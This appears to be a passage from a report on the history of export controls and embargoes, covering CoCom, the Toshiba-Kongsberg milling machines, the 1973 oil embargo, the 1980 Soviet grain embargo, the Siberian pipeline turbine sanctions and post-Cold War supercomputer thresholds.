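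- **Products that come with extensive know-how.** Computers and jet engines, for example, may come with detailed instructions for operation and maintenance. This know-how is usually somewhat out of date, because it goes back to when the product was designed.

Keystone equipment is machinery that completes a production line. Suppose a line needs nineteen general-purpose machines that anyone can buy and one specialised machine that only two firms make. Without the specialised machine, the other nineteen can't produce the part. American bomber planners had looked for a similar bottleneck when they targeted Schweinfurt's ball-bearing plants. But factories use up bearings, while they keep machines for years, so a control on keystone machines must stop nearly every sale.

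The task force also ranked seventeen ways of transferring technology. It placed the active ones, in which the seller works closely with the buyer, at the top. All four subcommittees gave high ratings for effectiveness to joint ventures, licences with extensive teaching, and turnkey factories, which a foreign firm builds and hands over ready to run. They gave the lowest rating to trade exhibitions, sales literature and products sold without maintenance data. A licence could rank near the top or the bottom, depending on whether the seller taught the buyer or only granted the right to use a patent. Bucy's group admitted that the ranking was arbitrary, but the ratings for the four industries agreed closely.

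In active transfer, the buyer tries out what it has learned, runs into difficulties and asks more questions, usually for several years. Taking a product apart to learn how to make it, known as reverse engineering, rarely reveals current manufacturing methods. The task force concluded that officials should judge a product by what it enables the buyer to do and pay less attention to promises about its use.

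A buyer can learn this way only if it has money, a clear goal, competent engineers, and suppliers of parts and instruments. The task force believed that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe met these conditions. Much of the later argument about CoCom depends on whether they did.

The task force thought export controls should protect lead time, the number of years by which the United States was ahead. Small, evolutionary improvements spread fairly quickly whatever governments do. If Soviet engineers would master a technique within a year anyway, selling it to them shortens the lead by a year at most. A revolutionary advance breaks with existing practice, and at first very few people understand it. The task force wanted to withhold all the key elements of such an advance. This is an argument about supplier concentration, and it implies that governments should control a technology early, before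 more firms master it.

Bucy's group saw little point in attaching conditions to the release of know-how, since nobody can take it back. Buyers of sensitive goods signed statements promising civilian use, and sellers of large computers sometimes kept staff on site and filed monthly accounts of how the buyer used the machine. This monitoring required companies to report their own customers, which few would want to do. Inspectors also could not stop Soviet programmers from learning on a civilian computer and then using their skills at a weapons laboratory.

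The critical know-how also varied by industry. For jet engines, it was mainly in design and development. The semiconductor subcommittee, whose members included Gordon Moore of Intel, considered manufacturing know-how central to its industry. On that view, a rival learns far less from obtaining a few advanced chips than from getting help with running the factory.

Companies could not be relied on to guard this knowledge. In semiconductors, airframes and instruments, some firms had sold know-how that their competitors considered secret, often for cash or exclusive access to a state-controlled market. Jet-engine makers had been more careful. The task force attributed this partly to their small number, but a recent incident had made it doubt them too.

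The allies were another weak point because some CoCom members had legal power to control products but not technical data. American businessmen often complained about a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the sale had probably already helped Soviet chipmaking.

### Eight hundred pages of critical technologies

Congress adopted the task force's approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979 and told the Defense Department to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List. The department organised it around fifteen broad areas, including software, sensors and underwater systems. By 1987 the full list was a classified document of 800 pages.

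That year a panel of the US National Academies reviewed the whole control system. In the chapter *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the panel complained that the list set no priorities and ignored whether foreign firms already sold an item and whether a control on it could be enforced. The panel liked the Bucy criteria in theory but thought them extremely hard to apply. Experts disagreed widely about what counted as "critical", "revolutionary" or "keystone". It was also hard to define know-how that a government could control without disrupting ordinary conversations among engineers.

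Bucy's group had proposed tighter control of know-how in return for freer sales of products. Officials pursued the tighter control much more eagerly than the freer sales. In 1985 about 40 percent of American exports of non-military manufactured goods, worth some $62 billion, still needed a licence that required prior approval.

Many of these goods had become what the panel called "technological commodities", such as some personal computers and memory chips. They were complex products, but so many firms made and sold them that the panel considered them impractical to control. A US customs officer stationed abroad told the panel, "We spend most of our time chasing after PCs."

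### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet submarines

In the early 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which cut metal into complex shapes. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard that made submarine propellers. A more accurately shaped propeller makes less noise, and NATO found submarines largely by listening for them.

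CoCom rules forbade the sale. Galeev and Sastry write that Norway's trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while Japan's recorded the machines as an older model that CoCom did not restrict. The affair became a public scandal in 1987, and the United States imposed penalties on both suppliers.

These machines came close to the task force's idea of keystone equipment, and the known sellers were all in CoCom countries. Toshiba refused to sell at first, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. The French government later defended that sale partly on the grounds that CoCom "did not work very well", as Lind and Mastanduno recount. Once the Soviet Union could buy from France, Toshiba's refusal lost Toshiba an order without making anyone safer. Having few suppliers makes a ban easier to organise and police, but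 if only one of them breaks it, that supplier may win the whole market, so each has a strong reason to cheat.

The case also supports the claim that one leak can do lasting harm, since a milling machine can shape propellers for many years. But the suppliers were still updating and adjusting the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984. If Western officials had discovered the sale sooner, they could have cut off that help and perhaps limited the damage. A leaked machine that depends on its maker for service is easier to disable than leaked know-how.

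It is uncertain how much the machines contributed to quieter submarines. A Russian expert on submarine noise, quoted on the message board of IUSSCAA, an association of veterans of the US Navy's underwater listening network, attributes progress in the 1980s to making gears and shafts, as well as propellers, much more accurately. Larson, in *The Soviet Navy Had Help in Building This Submarine*, reports that some in the navy linked the quieter Victor III submarines to John Walker, an American who sold naval codes to the Soviet Union. The first Victor IIIs entered service in the late 1970s, before the milling machines arrived, so the machines can't explain the original design. The affair is much stronger evidence that suppliers can break an embargo even when there are few of them than that the machines changed the naval balance.

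### How far the embargo held the Soviet Union back

Most estimates of CoCom's effect are in years of lead. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work and had served on Bucy's task force, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain was assessing his own programme, and his figure describes the whole lead without separating out the part that came from controls.

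In 1982 the CIA reported that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Its deputy director, John McMahon, said Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. They got some of it from open sources and the rest by spying.

The best evidence comes from the Farewell papers, internal Soviet documents about the programme for collecting Western technology, which French intelligence obtained in 1981. *Balancing the National Interest*, the summary of the National Academies' 1987 report, puts the programme's 1980 budget at well over $1 billion. The Soviets estimated that about 70 percent of the items they targeted and acquired were under some form of export control. The share was the same in 1981–85 as in the previous five years, though Western governments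 had tightened their controls.

But the same documents suggest that the Soviet Union met only about a third of its requirements each year. Western intelligence agencies estimated that it paid at least twice the market price for what it acquired illegally. The National Academies panel concluded from this limited evidence that controls made acquisition slower and more expensive but rarely stopped a determined Soviet effort completely. The one-third figure may make the controls look more effective than they were. Galeev and Sastry report that Soviet ministries often asked several intelligence agencies for the same computer, and these duplicates would have inflated the list of unmet requirements.

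Estimates of the technological gap are hard to reconcile. The Defense Department used the Farewell papers to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Mountain's figure for 1978 was already lower than that. The Academy panel put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign that the gap was closing. These estimates may well have measured different things, such as the best chip in a laboratory and the chips in working missiles.

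They also don't show what would have happened without CoCom. Philip Hanson's 1981 study of Soviet trade in technology, which Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concludes that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay progress. Later evidence does not justify much more confidence.

### What the controls cost the United States

A 1985 Defense Department study tried to estimate the benefits of controls in dollars. Military and technical experts picked 79 important cases from about 2,000 licence applications, most of them rejected. They estimated that approving such sales would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over thirteen years. But they did not check whether the Soviets could get the technology elsewhere or make use of it. The Academy panel asked for the data behind the estimates and never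 received them.

The panel's consultants estimated that controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985. Lost sales to other Western countries accounted for $5.9 billion, and lost sales to the Eastern bloc for only $1.4 billion. The remaining $2 billion came in equal parts from administrative costs, reduced research spending, denied licences and lost profits at foreign affiliates. They also calculated a loss of 188,000 jobs and $17.1 billion in national output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

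These figures compare the American system with a hypothetical one in which every CoCom country applied the same rules. They measure the cost of being stricter than the allies and leave out most of the cost of the shared embargo. The panel published the estimates but said it had not based its recommendations on them. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, dismissed the panel as "largely interested parties", since it included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. But a former Air Force chief of staff led it, and its members included a former defence secretary.

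A change in the rules for laboratory instruments provides better evidence, though on a much smaller scale. In April 1984 the Commerce Department lifted controls on about half the categories of analytic instruments that had needed a licence, but eight months later it reimposed many of them. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7 percent above the level they would otherwise have reached, then fell 12 percent below it after the controls returned. Foreign competitors were ready to take some of this business. In one type of instrument, German and Japanese firms already held two-thirds of the world market.

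### Leaks and the failure to absorb

Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though they also describe weak enforcement and frequent smuggling. Lind and Mastanduno emphasise the leaks and say the Soviet Union's own economy held it back more than CoCom did. Both pairs of writers accept that much controlled technology got through and that the Soviets used it badly. They differ mainly in how much credit they give the embargo for keeping the Soviet Union behind.

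Lind and Mastanduno base their case on how Soviet industry operated. Factory managers had production quotas, and stopping a line to install a new process could make them miss their targets. They had no competitors and few direct links with firms in other industries. Copying Western products also took so long that the West usually had newer ones by the time a Soviet plant was running. Galeev and Sastry add that Soviet organisations bid against each other for restricted equipment. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

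The embargo may have caused some of this failure. Smuggled machines usually come without instructors or a reliable supply of spare parts, and the Bucy task force thought effective technology transfer depended on teaching. Even when the embargo failed to stop machines, it could have prevented engineers from learning to use them well.

Evidence from the Soviet chemical industry suggests that this was not the main problem. Its managers bought equipment from Western firms and could ask the sellers for help, yet Hanson found that the imports led to continued dependence on the West. In one case, managers made British suppliers expand the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". This evidence favours Lind and Mastanduno, and it implies that an embargo as leaky as CoCom's would do less to hold back a country whose firms learn quickly. Even in the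 Soviet Union, the weapons industries, which had priority for engineers and equipment, did much better. The Academy panel found that some Soviet equipment in service was as modern as its Western counterparts.

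## Oil, soybeans, grain and pipeline turbines, 1973 to 1982

CoCom worked in secret, but between 1973 and 1982 governments also withheld goods openly in four disputes. Arab producers withheld oil to press Western countries to stop supporting Israel. The United States withheld soybeans to keep food cheap at home, and later grain and then turbine parts to punish the Soviet Union. In each case, the countries withholding the goods supplied a large share of them, but the results differed considerably.

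| Good withheld | Senders' share | Who could replace it | Time to replace it | Cost to the senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, 1973–74 | About a third of world output | Other producers, by exchanging customers | Weeks for the ban on named countries, years for the cut in output | None at first, because the price rose so much |
| Soybeans, 1973 | About nine-tenths of Japan's imports | Brazil, later | Years | Japanese trust, and perhaps some of the market |
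| Grain, 1980–81 | 72 percent of expected Soviet imports | Argentina, Australia, Canada and others | About half within nine months | Lost market share and payments to farmers |
| Turbine rotors, 1981–82 | 120 of 160 sets on order | One French company, and Soviet factories | One to two years, by estimates at the time | Lost contracts and a quarrel with allies |

### Arab oil

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Eleven days later most Arab oil producers agreed to reduce their output by at least 5 percent a month until Israel left the land it had occupied in 1967. After President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid to Israel, the producers also stopped selling oil to the United States, and soon afterwards to the Netherlands. The cut in output had a much larger effect than the ban on named countries, although people usually call the episode an embargo.

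International oil companies got around the ban by sending more Iranian and Nigerian oil to the United States and the Netherlands, and more Arab oil to other importers. Crude oils differ in weight and sulphur content, so the companies couldn't swap every cargo, but most refineries could handle a fair range of crudes.

Suppose Arab producers export 60 units of oil and other producers export 40. The United States imports 20 units, 10 of them Arab. If the Arab producers refuse to sell to the United States but keep their output the same, they have 10 units to sell elsewhere. The countries that buy those 10 units need 10 fewer from non-Arab producers such as Iran or Nigeria, and that oil can go to the United States. Every country gets as much oil as before but pays slightly more for shipping. The ban would cause an American shortage only if the United States needed to import more than the 40 units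 that the other producers export.

This is why it is hard to deny a uniform good to one country. Outside suppliers can change customers without producing more. A sender therefore needs to compare the target's needs with outsiders' total exports, which may be many times what they have been selling to the target.

Rerouting shipments could not make up for the cut in output. By November 1973 Arab production had fallen by more than 4 million barrels a day, about 7 percent of world output. Buyers everywhere bid for the remaining oil, and the official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel at the start of October to $11.65 in January 1974.

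If σ for oil is 0.1 over a few months, a 7 percent cut multiplies the price by 0.93^(−10), or about 2.1, but the price actually rose nearly fourfold. Companies and drivers were rushing to fill their tanks, and the Gulf governments, including non-Arab Iran, had begun setting the official price themselves. The price also stayed high after the Arab producers restored output in 1974, so the cut can't explain the whole increase.

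Most of the producers lifted the oil embargo on the United States in March 1974, when Israel still held nearly all the land it had taken in 1967. The European Community and Japan had moved closer to the Arab position in public statements the previous November. Most of these countries were not under the embargo, but they depended heavily on imported oil, so the threat of further cuts in output probably influenced them more than the embargo did.

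Embargoes usually cost the sender money, but the oil embargo earned the producers more. A producer that sells a quarter less oil at four times the price takes in three times as much. The producers lost sales later, as importers used less oil and drilled for more in Alaska and the North Sea. By 1985 OPEC, the exporters' organisation to which the main Arab producers belonged, was pumping about half as much as in 1979. Western Europe also looked for other fuels. The CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982) says West European governments wanted Siberian gas mainly to depend less on OPEC.

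### American soybeans and Brazilian farms

In the summer of 1973, the US government banned all exports of soybeans, cottonseed and their products because it was worried about supplies at home (farmdoc daily, 2018). The ban was not aimed at any foreign country. Prices had soared, partly because the anchovy catch off Peru had failed and livestock farmers were buying soybean meal instead of fishmeal. Within days the government replaced the ban with licences that let exporters fill about half of their soybean contracts, and it lifted the restrictions that autumn.

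Japan bought about nine-tenths of its soybeans from the United States, and many Japanese people ate them every day as tofu, miso or soy sauce. It imported more than 3 million tons a year, more than all exporters other than the United States sold combined, so a long American embargo would have left it short even if they had sent it their entire supply. This embargo ended before Japan ran out, but it alarmed the Japanese government.

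Japan responded by investing in Brazilian farming. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka visited Brazil in 1974, and the two governments later set up a joint programme, Prodecer, to farm the *cerrado*, a huge savanna with acid soil. The programme's first farms started around 1980, and it eventually covered about 350,000 hectares.

Brazil, now the world's largest soybean exporter, was expanding its harvest quickly before the embargo, so the dates don't fit well with the common view that the embargo led to its success. The harvest rose from about 1.5 million tons in 1970 to about 5 million in 1973, and farmers had brought in the 1973 crop before the embargo began. They were responding to rising world prices and cheap government credit. For the rest of the 1970s, most of the growth was in the southern states, outside the cerrado. Embrapa, the state research company that later bred soybeans for the tropics,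 was also founded slightly before the embargo.

Japanese money helped to open the cerrado, and Prodecer may have persuaded other farmers and banks that crops would grow there. But by 2000 Brazil had more than 13 million hectares of soybeans. Even if Prodecer's farmers had grown only soybeans, their land would have made up less than 3 percent of that area. The embargo probably sped up a change that was already well under way.

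Economists also disagree about how much the embargo damaged American farming. *Embargoes, Surplus Disposal, and U.S. Agriculture*, from the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, concludes that the short embargoes of the 1970s had little lasting effect on trade, prices or farm income. Farmdoc daily suggests considering the embargoes together. The United States also suspended grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1974 and to the Soviet Union and Poland in 1975, and the 1980 embargo was the fourth interruption in seven years. The interruptions probably had a larger effect together than separately, because an importer may overlook one but will look for other suppliers if they keep happening. This would be difficult to measure because so much else in world farming changed in the same years.

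### Grain for the Soviet Union

On 4 January 1980, days after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, President Carter cancelled most American grain sales to the Soviet Union. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Grain Embargo*, a five-year agreement let Soviet buyers take 8 million tons a year without special permission. Carter allowed those sales to continue but withheld another 17 million tons that his officials had approved in October 1979.

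The embargo followed a poor 1979 harvest, when the Soviet government was relying on imported grain to feed its livestock. The CIA's *USSR* (1981) compares the imports the agency had expected in the year to September 1980 with its estimate of what arrived.

| Supplier | Expected before the embargo (million tons) | Arrived (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 |
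| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| All others | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Total | 36.0 | 27.6 |

The last row of suppliers includes about half a million tons of American grain that the CIA assumed had reached the Soviet Union through other countries. The CIA found no evidence of larger diversions. Other exporters therefore replaced about half of the 17 million tons, and total Soviet imports fell by almost a quarter.

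The United States had tried to form a coalition, but when its officials met the other main exporters on 12 January, none agreed to sell less. Argentina refused to cooperate. Australia, Canada and the European Community promised not to replace the missing American grain and to keep to "traditional or historic levels", which in practice meant selling as much as in any earlier year, or more. In return, the United States promised to stay out of the other exporters' usual markets. Canada and Australia thought it broke that promise when it signed a grain agreement with China.

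Canada, Australia, Argentina and Western Europe together exported far more than the 36 million tons the Soviet Union wanted, so in principle they could have replaced all the American grain by redirecting their exports. The formula of Hausmann and colleagues also implies a small effect. If σ between different countries' grain is 20, a reasonable guess for such a uniform good, losing suppliers with 72 percent of the market raises a buyer's costs by only about 7 percent. But the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can deliver any amount at the old price.

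Soviet ports were one limit on replacing American grain with Argentine grain. American grain came in large ships from deep harbours, but Argentina's shallow ports could load only smaller ones, so the same amount of Argentine grain took about twice as many ships. These ships crowded the Soviet docks and took longer to unload. The CIA doubted that the Soviet Union could have handled much more grain that year even if sellers had offered it. Argentina's maize and soybeans also weren't ready until April.

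The other exporters' promises may have helped a little. In January 1980 American officials estimated that the Soviet Union would replace 12–15 million tons if the other exporters ignored the embargo and 6–9 million if they cooperated. It actually replaced about 8.6 million. However, crowded ports could have produced a similar result without any cooperation.

The effect on Soviet diets was small. The missing imports equaled about 8 percent of the grain available for animal feed, but the government drew on its stocks to cut the loss to about 2 percent. Meat production in 1980 was 3 percent lower than in 1979. Stocks were very low when the next harvest also failed, but by then the embargo was weakening. The CIA expected Soviet imports to reach 34 million tons the following year even if the embargo continued.

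Zeimetz (1987), an economist at the Department of Agriculture, reached a similar conclusion in *Effects on the USSR of the 1980 U.S. Embargo on Agricultural Exports*. Zeimetz finds that the embargo had little short-term effect on Soviet livestock, because the country had stocks and could buy from other suppliers. In the longer term, the Soviet government reconsidered its growing dependence on imported grain. Zeimetz attributes this partly to the embargo, but also to poor harvests, a lack of foreign currency and the falling value of Soviet energy exports relative to food.

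The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* argues that such assessments are too low. It says the harvest was so bad that Soviet officials would have wanted another 15–20 million tons to maintain their herds but could not get it. It also notes that cattle at slaughter weighed 5 percent less in 1980 than in 1978, and pigs 8 percent less. But the CIA thought Soviet ports were close to their limit at 36 million tons, so most of that extra grain could not have entered the country. The poor harvest would also have made the animals lighter even without the embargo.

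American farmers and taxpayers also paid for the embargo. Cochrane, an economist at the University of Minnesota, records that Carter had told the Agriculture Department to protect farmers by buying crops and supporting prices. J.B. Penn, who headed the department's economic research in 1980, recalls in Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath* that "prices just tanked", though there were already large surpluses. The Office of Technology Assessment judged in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983) that the embargo cost the American economy at least as much as the Soviet one.

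President Reagan lifted the grain embargo in April 1981, but American farmers did not regain their earlier share of the Soviet market. Zeimetz gives several reasons, including the embargo, doubts about whether the United States would renew the grain agreement, and stronger competition from other exporters. The Economic Research Service attributes the farm crisis of the 1980s mainly to recession, high interest rates and the value of the dollar, though many farmers blamed the embargo.

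### Turbines for the Siberian pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 4,650-kilometre pipeline to carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. The plans included 41 compressor stations to keep the gas moving, and gas turbines would drive the compressors. A turbine burns some of the gas from the pipe, and the hot exhaust spins a bladed shaft called the rotor.

The Soviet Union ordered 120 large turbines from AEG-Kanis in West Germany, Nuovo Pignone in Italy and John Brown in Britain. All three built them to a design by the American company General Electric (GE), which was to supply every rotor. At the end of December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, Reagan banned sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. GE lost a $175 million contract, and the three European companies were left with only the roughly 20 sets of rotors already in Europe.

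The same ban covered pipelayers, the tractors that lower pipe into a trench, but the Soviet Union found another supplier almost at once. The American maker, Caterpillar, had just obtained a licence to sell it 200. A company spokesman told Multinational Monitor (1982), "If you can't buy from Caterpillar, you simply buy from Komatsu." *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) reports that Komatsu, a Japanese company, then signed contracts for 900 pipelayers.

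Rotors were much harder to replace. Alsthom-Atlantique, in France, was the only other Western company with both a GE licence to make them and a suitable factory. It had bought the design and all the drawings in 1980 and could make the rotors without GE's help. The Soviet Union had ordered 40 sets from it in November 1981, before the ban.

GE therefore held 120 of the 160 sets on order and Alsthom held 40, which gives an HHI of 75² + 25², or 6,250. The HHI for the expected Soviet grain imports is about 5,400. Although the two figures are close, the United States needed several governments to restrain thousands of farmers and traders for the grain embargo to work, whereas for the rotors it needed one French company not to supply them.

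Alsthom's rotors could also support a larger share of the gas flow than their share of the pipeline's 120 turbines. The power needed to push gas through a pipe rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so a pipeline with half its compressor power can still carry about 79 percent of its normal volume. A typical station ran two of its three turbines and kept the third as a spare, so about 80 of the 120 had to be working at any time. Alsthom's 40 rotors and the 20 already in Europe could have run three-quarters of those 80, enough to move about 90 percent of the gas, with nothing in reserve for breakdowns. The CIA calculated that even 85 percent would be more than West European customers had agreed to buy.

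On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American licences, above all to stop Alsthom. The rule also applied to existing contracts, and West European governments considered it an attack on their sovereignty. Alsthom argued that under its licence it could not pass on GE's technology but was free to sell the rotors.

The CIA thought most of the European companies would probably comply with the export controls if their governments did not intervene. Alsthom had reason to comply because it had worked with GE for twenty years and the Soviet order was worth less than 3 percent of its annual sales. John Brown was in a worse position because it relied on GE for parts for all its other turbines, but losing the Soviet contract would have bankrupted its turbine business.

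The governments pressed the companies to deliver. In July France ordered its firms to honour their Soviet contracts and told Alsthom to go ahead with the 40 sets of rotors. Britain used a 1980 law on the protection of trading interests to order John Brown and three other companies to deliver. West Germany's government said it had no power to compel AEG-Kanis either way, but made clear that it wanted the turbines delivered. Italy announced that its companies would keep to their contracts.

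Dresser France, a compressor maker, was told by its American parent to stop work because of the US embargo, but the French government then requisitioned its services under a 1959 law. In late August a freighter left Le Havre with three of its compressors, and the United States cut Dresser France off from all American goods and technology. Nuovo Pignone had sent two compressors by 6 September, and a Soviet ship carrying six John Brown turbines left Glasgow a few days later, as The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR* reported. AEG-Kanis had shipped its first two turbines by early October. The United States cut these three companies off only from American oil and gas equipment and technology.

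Each government was more willing to restrict other countries' exports than its own. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that Europeans accused the United States of hypocrisy because it had resumed selling grain while asking them to give up pipeline contracts. Margaret Thatcher, usually one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend", as *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts.

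### How the pipeline dispute ended

On 9 November 1982, Reagan and his advisers discussed lifting the sanctions. The minutes of the National Security Council (1982) show that they disagreed about the prospect of Alsthom replacing GE. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said that Alsthom had shown no sign in four months that it could do so, and that most observers thought it would need at least two years. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, replied that nobody builds high-speed rotors in four months, and that Alsthom would move in if it saw GE shut out of the world market. He thought the sanctions were then at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years.

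Both men could have been right, because Alsthom had enough capacity for the 40 sets the Soviet Union had ordered but needed an expensive new plant to take over much of GE's business. A longer embargo would have given Alsthom a reason to build one.

George Shultz, the secretary of state, thought the sanctions had delayed the pipeline and put useful pressure on the allies. But he expected the Soviet Union to finish it, and he didn't want the sanctions still in force when it did, because they would look like a failure. Four days later Reagan lifted them. In his address (Reagan Library, 1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy, to strengthen existing controls on strategic goods, and to coordinate their export credits.

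The agreement was modest. Weinberger told the meeting that, apart from the pause in gas contracts, it was basically "an agreement to consider an agreement". France denied being part of it, according to *France remains apart from gasline accord* (Press, New Zealand, 1982). The pause did not affect existing contracts, which already covered most of the gas that the new pipeline would carry.

It is hard to say how much time the Soviet Union lost. The Reagan administration predicted a delay of up to two years. The CIA expected the pipeline to reach nearly full volume about a year late, while the Brookings economist Edward Hewett doubted that the embargo alone would cause any significant delay. All three forecasts came before the sanctions ended.

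Time's *East-West* reported a Soviet government announcement that Siberian gas had reached France on 1 January 1984. Existing pipelines had room for the first deliveries, so this doesn't prove the new line was complete. Oil & Gas Journal's *Gazprom's Yamal-Europe gas pipeline project nears start-up* dates the start of the new line to 1985 and calls the embargo "largely fruitless".

The embargo changed what Soviet factories made. During the 1970s the gas ministry preferred to import Western turbines, and Soviet attempts to build large ones made little progress. After the embargo the government gave the work top priority and adapted old aircraft engines. The CIA's *USSR* (1984) estimates that annual production of medium and large pipeline turbines rose from about 1,000 megawatts in 1981 to 2,100 in 1983.

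The extra turbine production was expensive, because much of it came from factories that would otherwise have made equipment for power stations and chemical plants. The CIA also expected the Soviet turbines to be less reliable and less efficient than Western ones. The Soviet Union equipped only about seven stations on the export line with its own turbines and used 99 of the Western ones for the rest. Even so, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would depend much less on Western turbines in the second half of the decade.

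The ban on spare parts may have been a more serious threat. Soviet pipelines already used nearly 300 Western turbines, and most needed parts from an American supplier. The CIA found no evidence that a shortage of parts had interrupted the flow of gas, though it thought engineers had probably postponed some maintenance. The embargo lasted less than a year, but the turbines would have gradually worn out under a longer one.

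American companies lost business outside the Soviet Union too. When the National Academies panel visited Europe a few years later, it heard repeatedly that firms were replacing American suppliers of controlled goods with others. According to the Los Angeles Times, the panel thought the oil and gas sanctions had helped convince these firms that the United States was an unreliable supplier.

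## Computers, encryption and satellites after the Cold War

The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave American companies an argument against controls that only cost them sales. *Export Controls* (1998), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, summarises the Act's test of foreign availability. A good is available if sources outside the United States offer it to the target of an American control without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the control cannot achieve its purpose.

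This turned the economics of substitution into legal conditions. "Comparable quality" depends on how readily buyers switch between different makers' products. "Sufficient quantity" concerns how much outsiders can supply, and "without restriction" excludes foreign sellers whose own governments apply similar controls. In the pipeline dispute, Komatsu's pipelayers would probably have met every condition. Alsthom's turbine rotors were comparable to General Electric's, but 40 sets were not enough for 120 turbines.

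The test leaves out some ways a target can replace a good. It does not cover American goods that reach the target through a reseller, and it is hard to apply to a different product that does the same job. GAO also thought that a target's ability to build its own version did not meet all the test's conditions. The president could relax a control without carrying out the test. These gaps mattered little for jet engines but became important when ordinary computers began doing the work of supercomputers.

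### Supercomputers from two countries

In the early 1980s almost all supercomputers came from the United States and Japan, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to control them together. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. A supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars and often needed liquid cooling, and the maker's engineers usually installed it. In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the US government, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained one during the Cold War.

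Personal computers were too common to control in this way, and in January 1985 the US Commerce Department lifted export controls on the simplest models, such as the IBM PC-XT. Officials then had to decide where to draw the line between the two kinds of machine.

From 1991, export controls defined supercomputers by their Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a figure calculated from a computer's hardware without considering its software. The United States and Japan agreed to treat any machine of 195 Mtops or more as a supercomputer. Within two years, makers of desktop workstations (powerful computers for engineers and designers) found some of their products counted as supercomputers. The Clinton administration wanted to raise the threshold to 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would accept only 1,500, which took effect in 1994.

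### The Stanford framework

Goodman and colleagues, working at Stanford University, tried to replace this bargaining with a method. They argued that controls on fast computers make sense only if three premises hold:

1. Some important military problems need a fast computer, and a slower one can't solve them or solves them badly.
2. Some hostile countries have the scientists and the armed forces to make use of the answers.
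3. Something about the computers makes it practical to control them.

If either of the first two premises fails, there is no reason for a control. If the third fails, a control may be desirable but won't work.

The premises limit where a government can sensibly set the control threshold. The lower bound is the power of the fastest computer that the target can get anyway, either because nobody can control its sale or because the target can build it. The upper bound is the power needed for the least demanding military task still out of the target's reach. If the lower bound is 4,000 Mtops and the next important task needs 7,000, any threshold between the two keeps the target from performing that task, and a threshold at 7,000 allows the most trade. If the lower bound rises to 8,000, no threshold can prevent the task, because the target can already get a computer powerful enough for it.

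To find the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues had to judge controllability, meaning how well governments and manufacturers can keep track of a machine and its use at a tolerable cost. They considered several factors:

- **Size.** A desktop machine is easy to move and runs in an ordinary room.
- **Numbers made.** A company can easily know where a dozen machines are, but not tens of thousands. Manufacturers' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
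- **Sources and sales channels.** Makers of the largest machines usually sold them directly. Digital Equipment Corporation sold most of its computers through dealers and resellers, so no single company followed a machine from the factory to its user.
- **Product cycles.** New workstation models appeared every 18 to 24 months, and owners soon sold the old ones second-hand.
- **Price.** Many university and company departments could buy a machine costing less than about half a million dollars on their own authority.
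- **Ease of upgrading.** In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold one computer with two processors for $128,000 and with eighteen for $1.2 million. A buyer could start with the small version and add processors later without telling the company.

They assumed that a model with these features became uncontrollable about two years after it first went on sale, so they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected this bound to reach about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

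They also considered what the target countries could build themselves. In 1986 India's weather bureau received an American Cray supercomputer under conditions that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, unhappy with the restrictions and the price of foreign machines, began building their own. Their Param 8600 of 1992 used up to 64 commercially available processors, and Indian institutes later sold Param machines to Germany, Canada and Britain. But by 1995 the best American workstations were faster than almost anything that India, China or Russia made, so American products set the lower bound.

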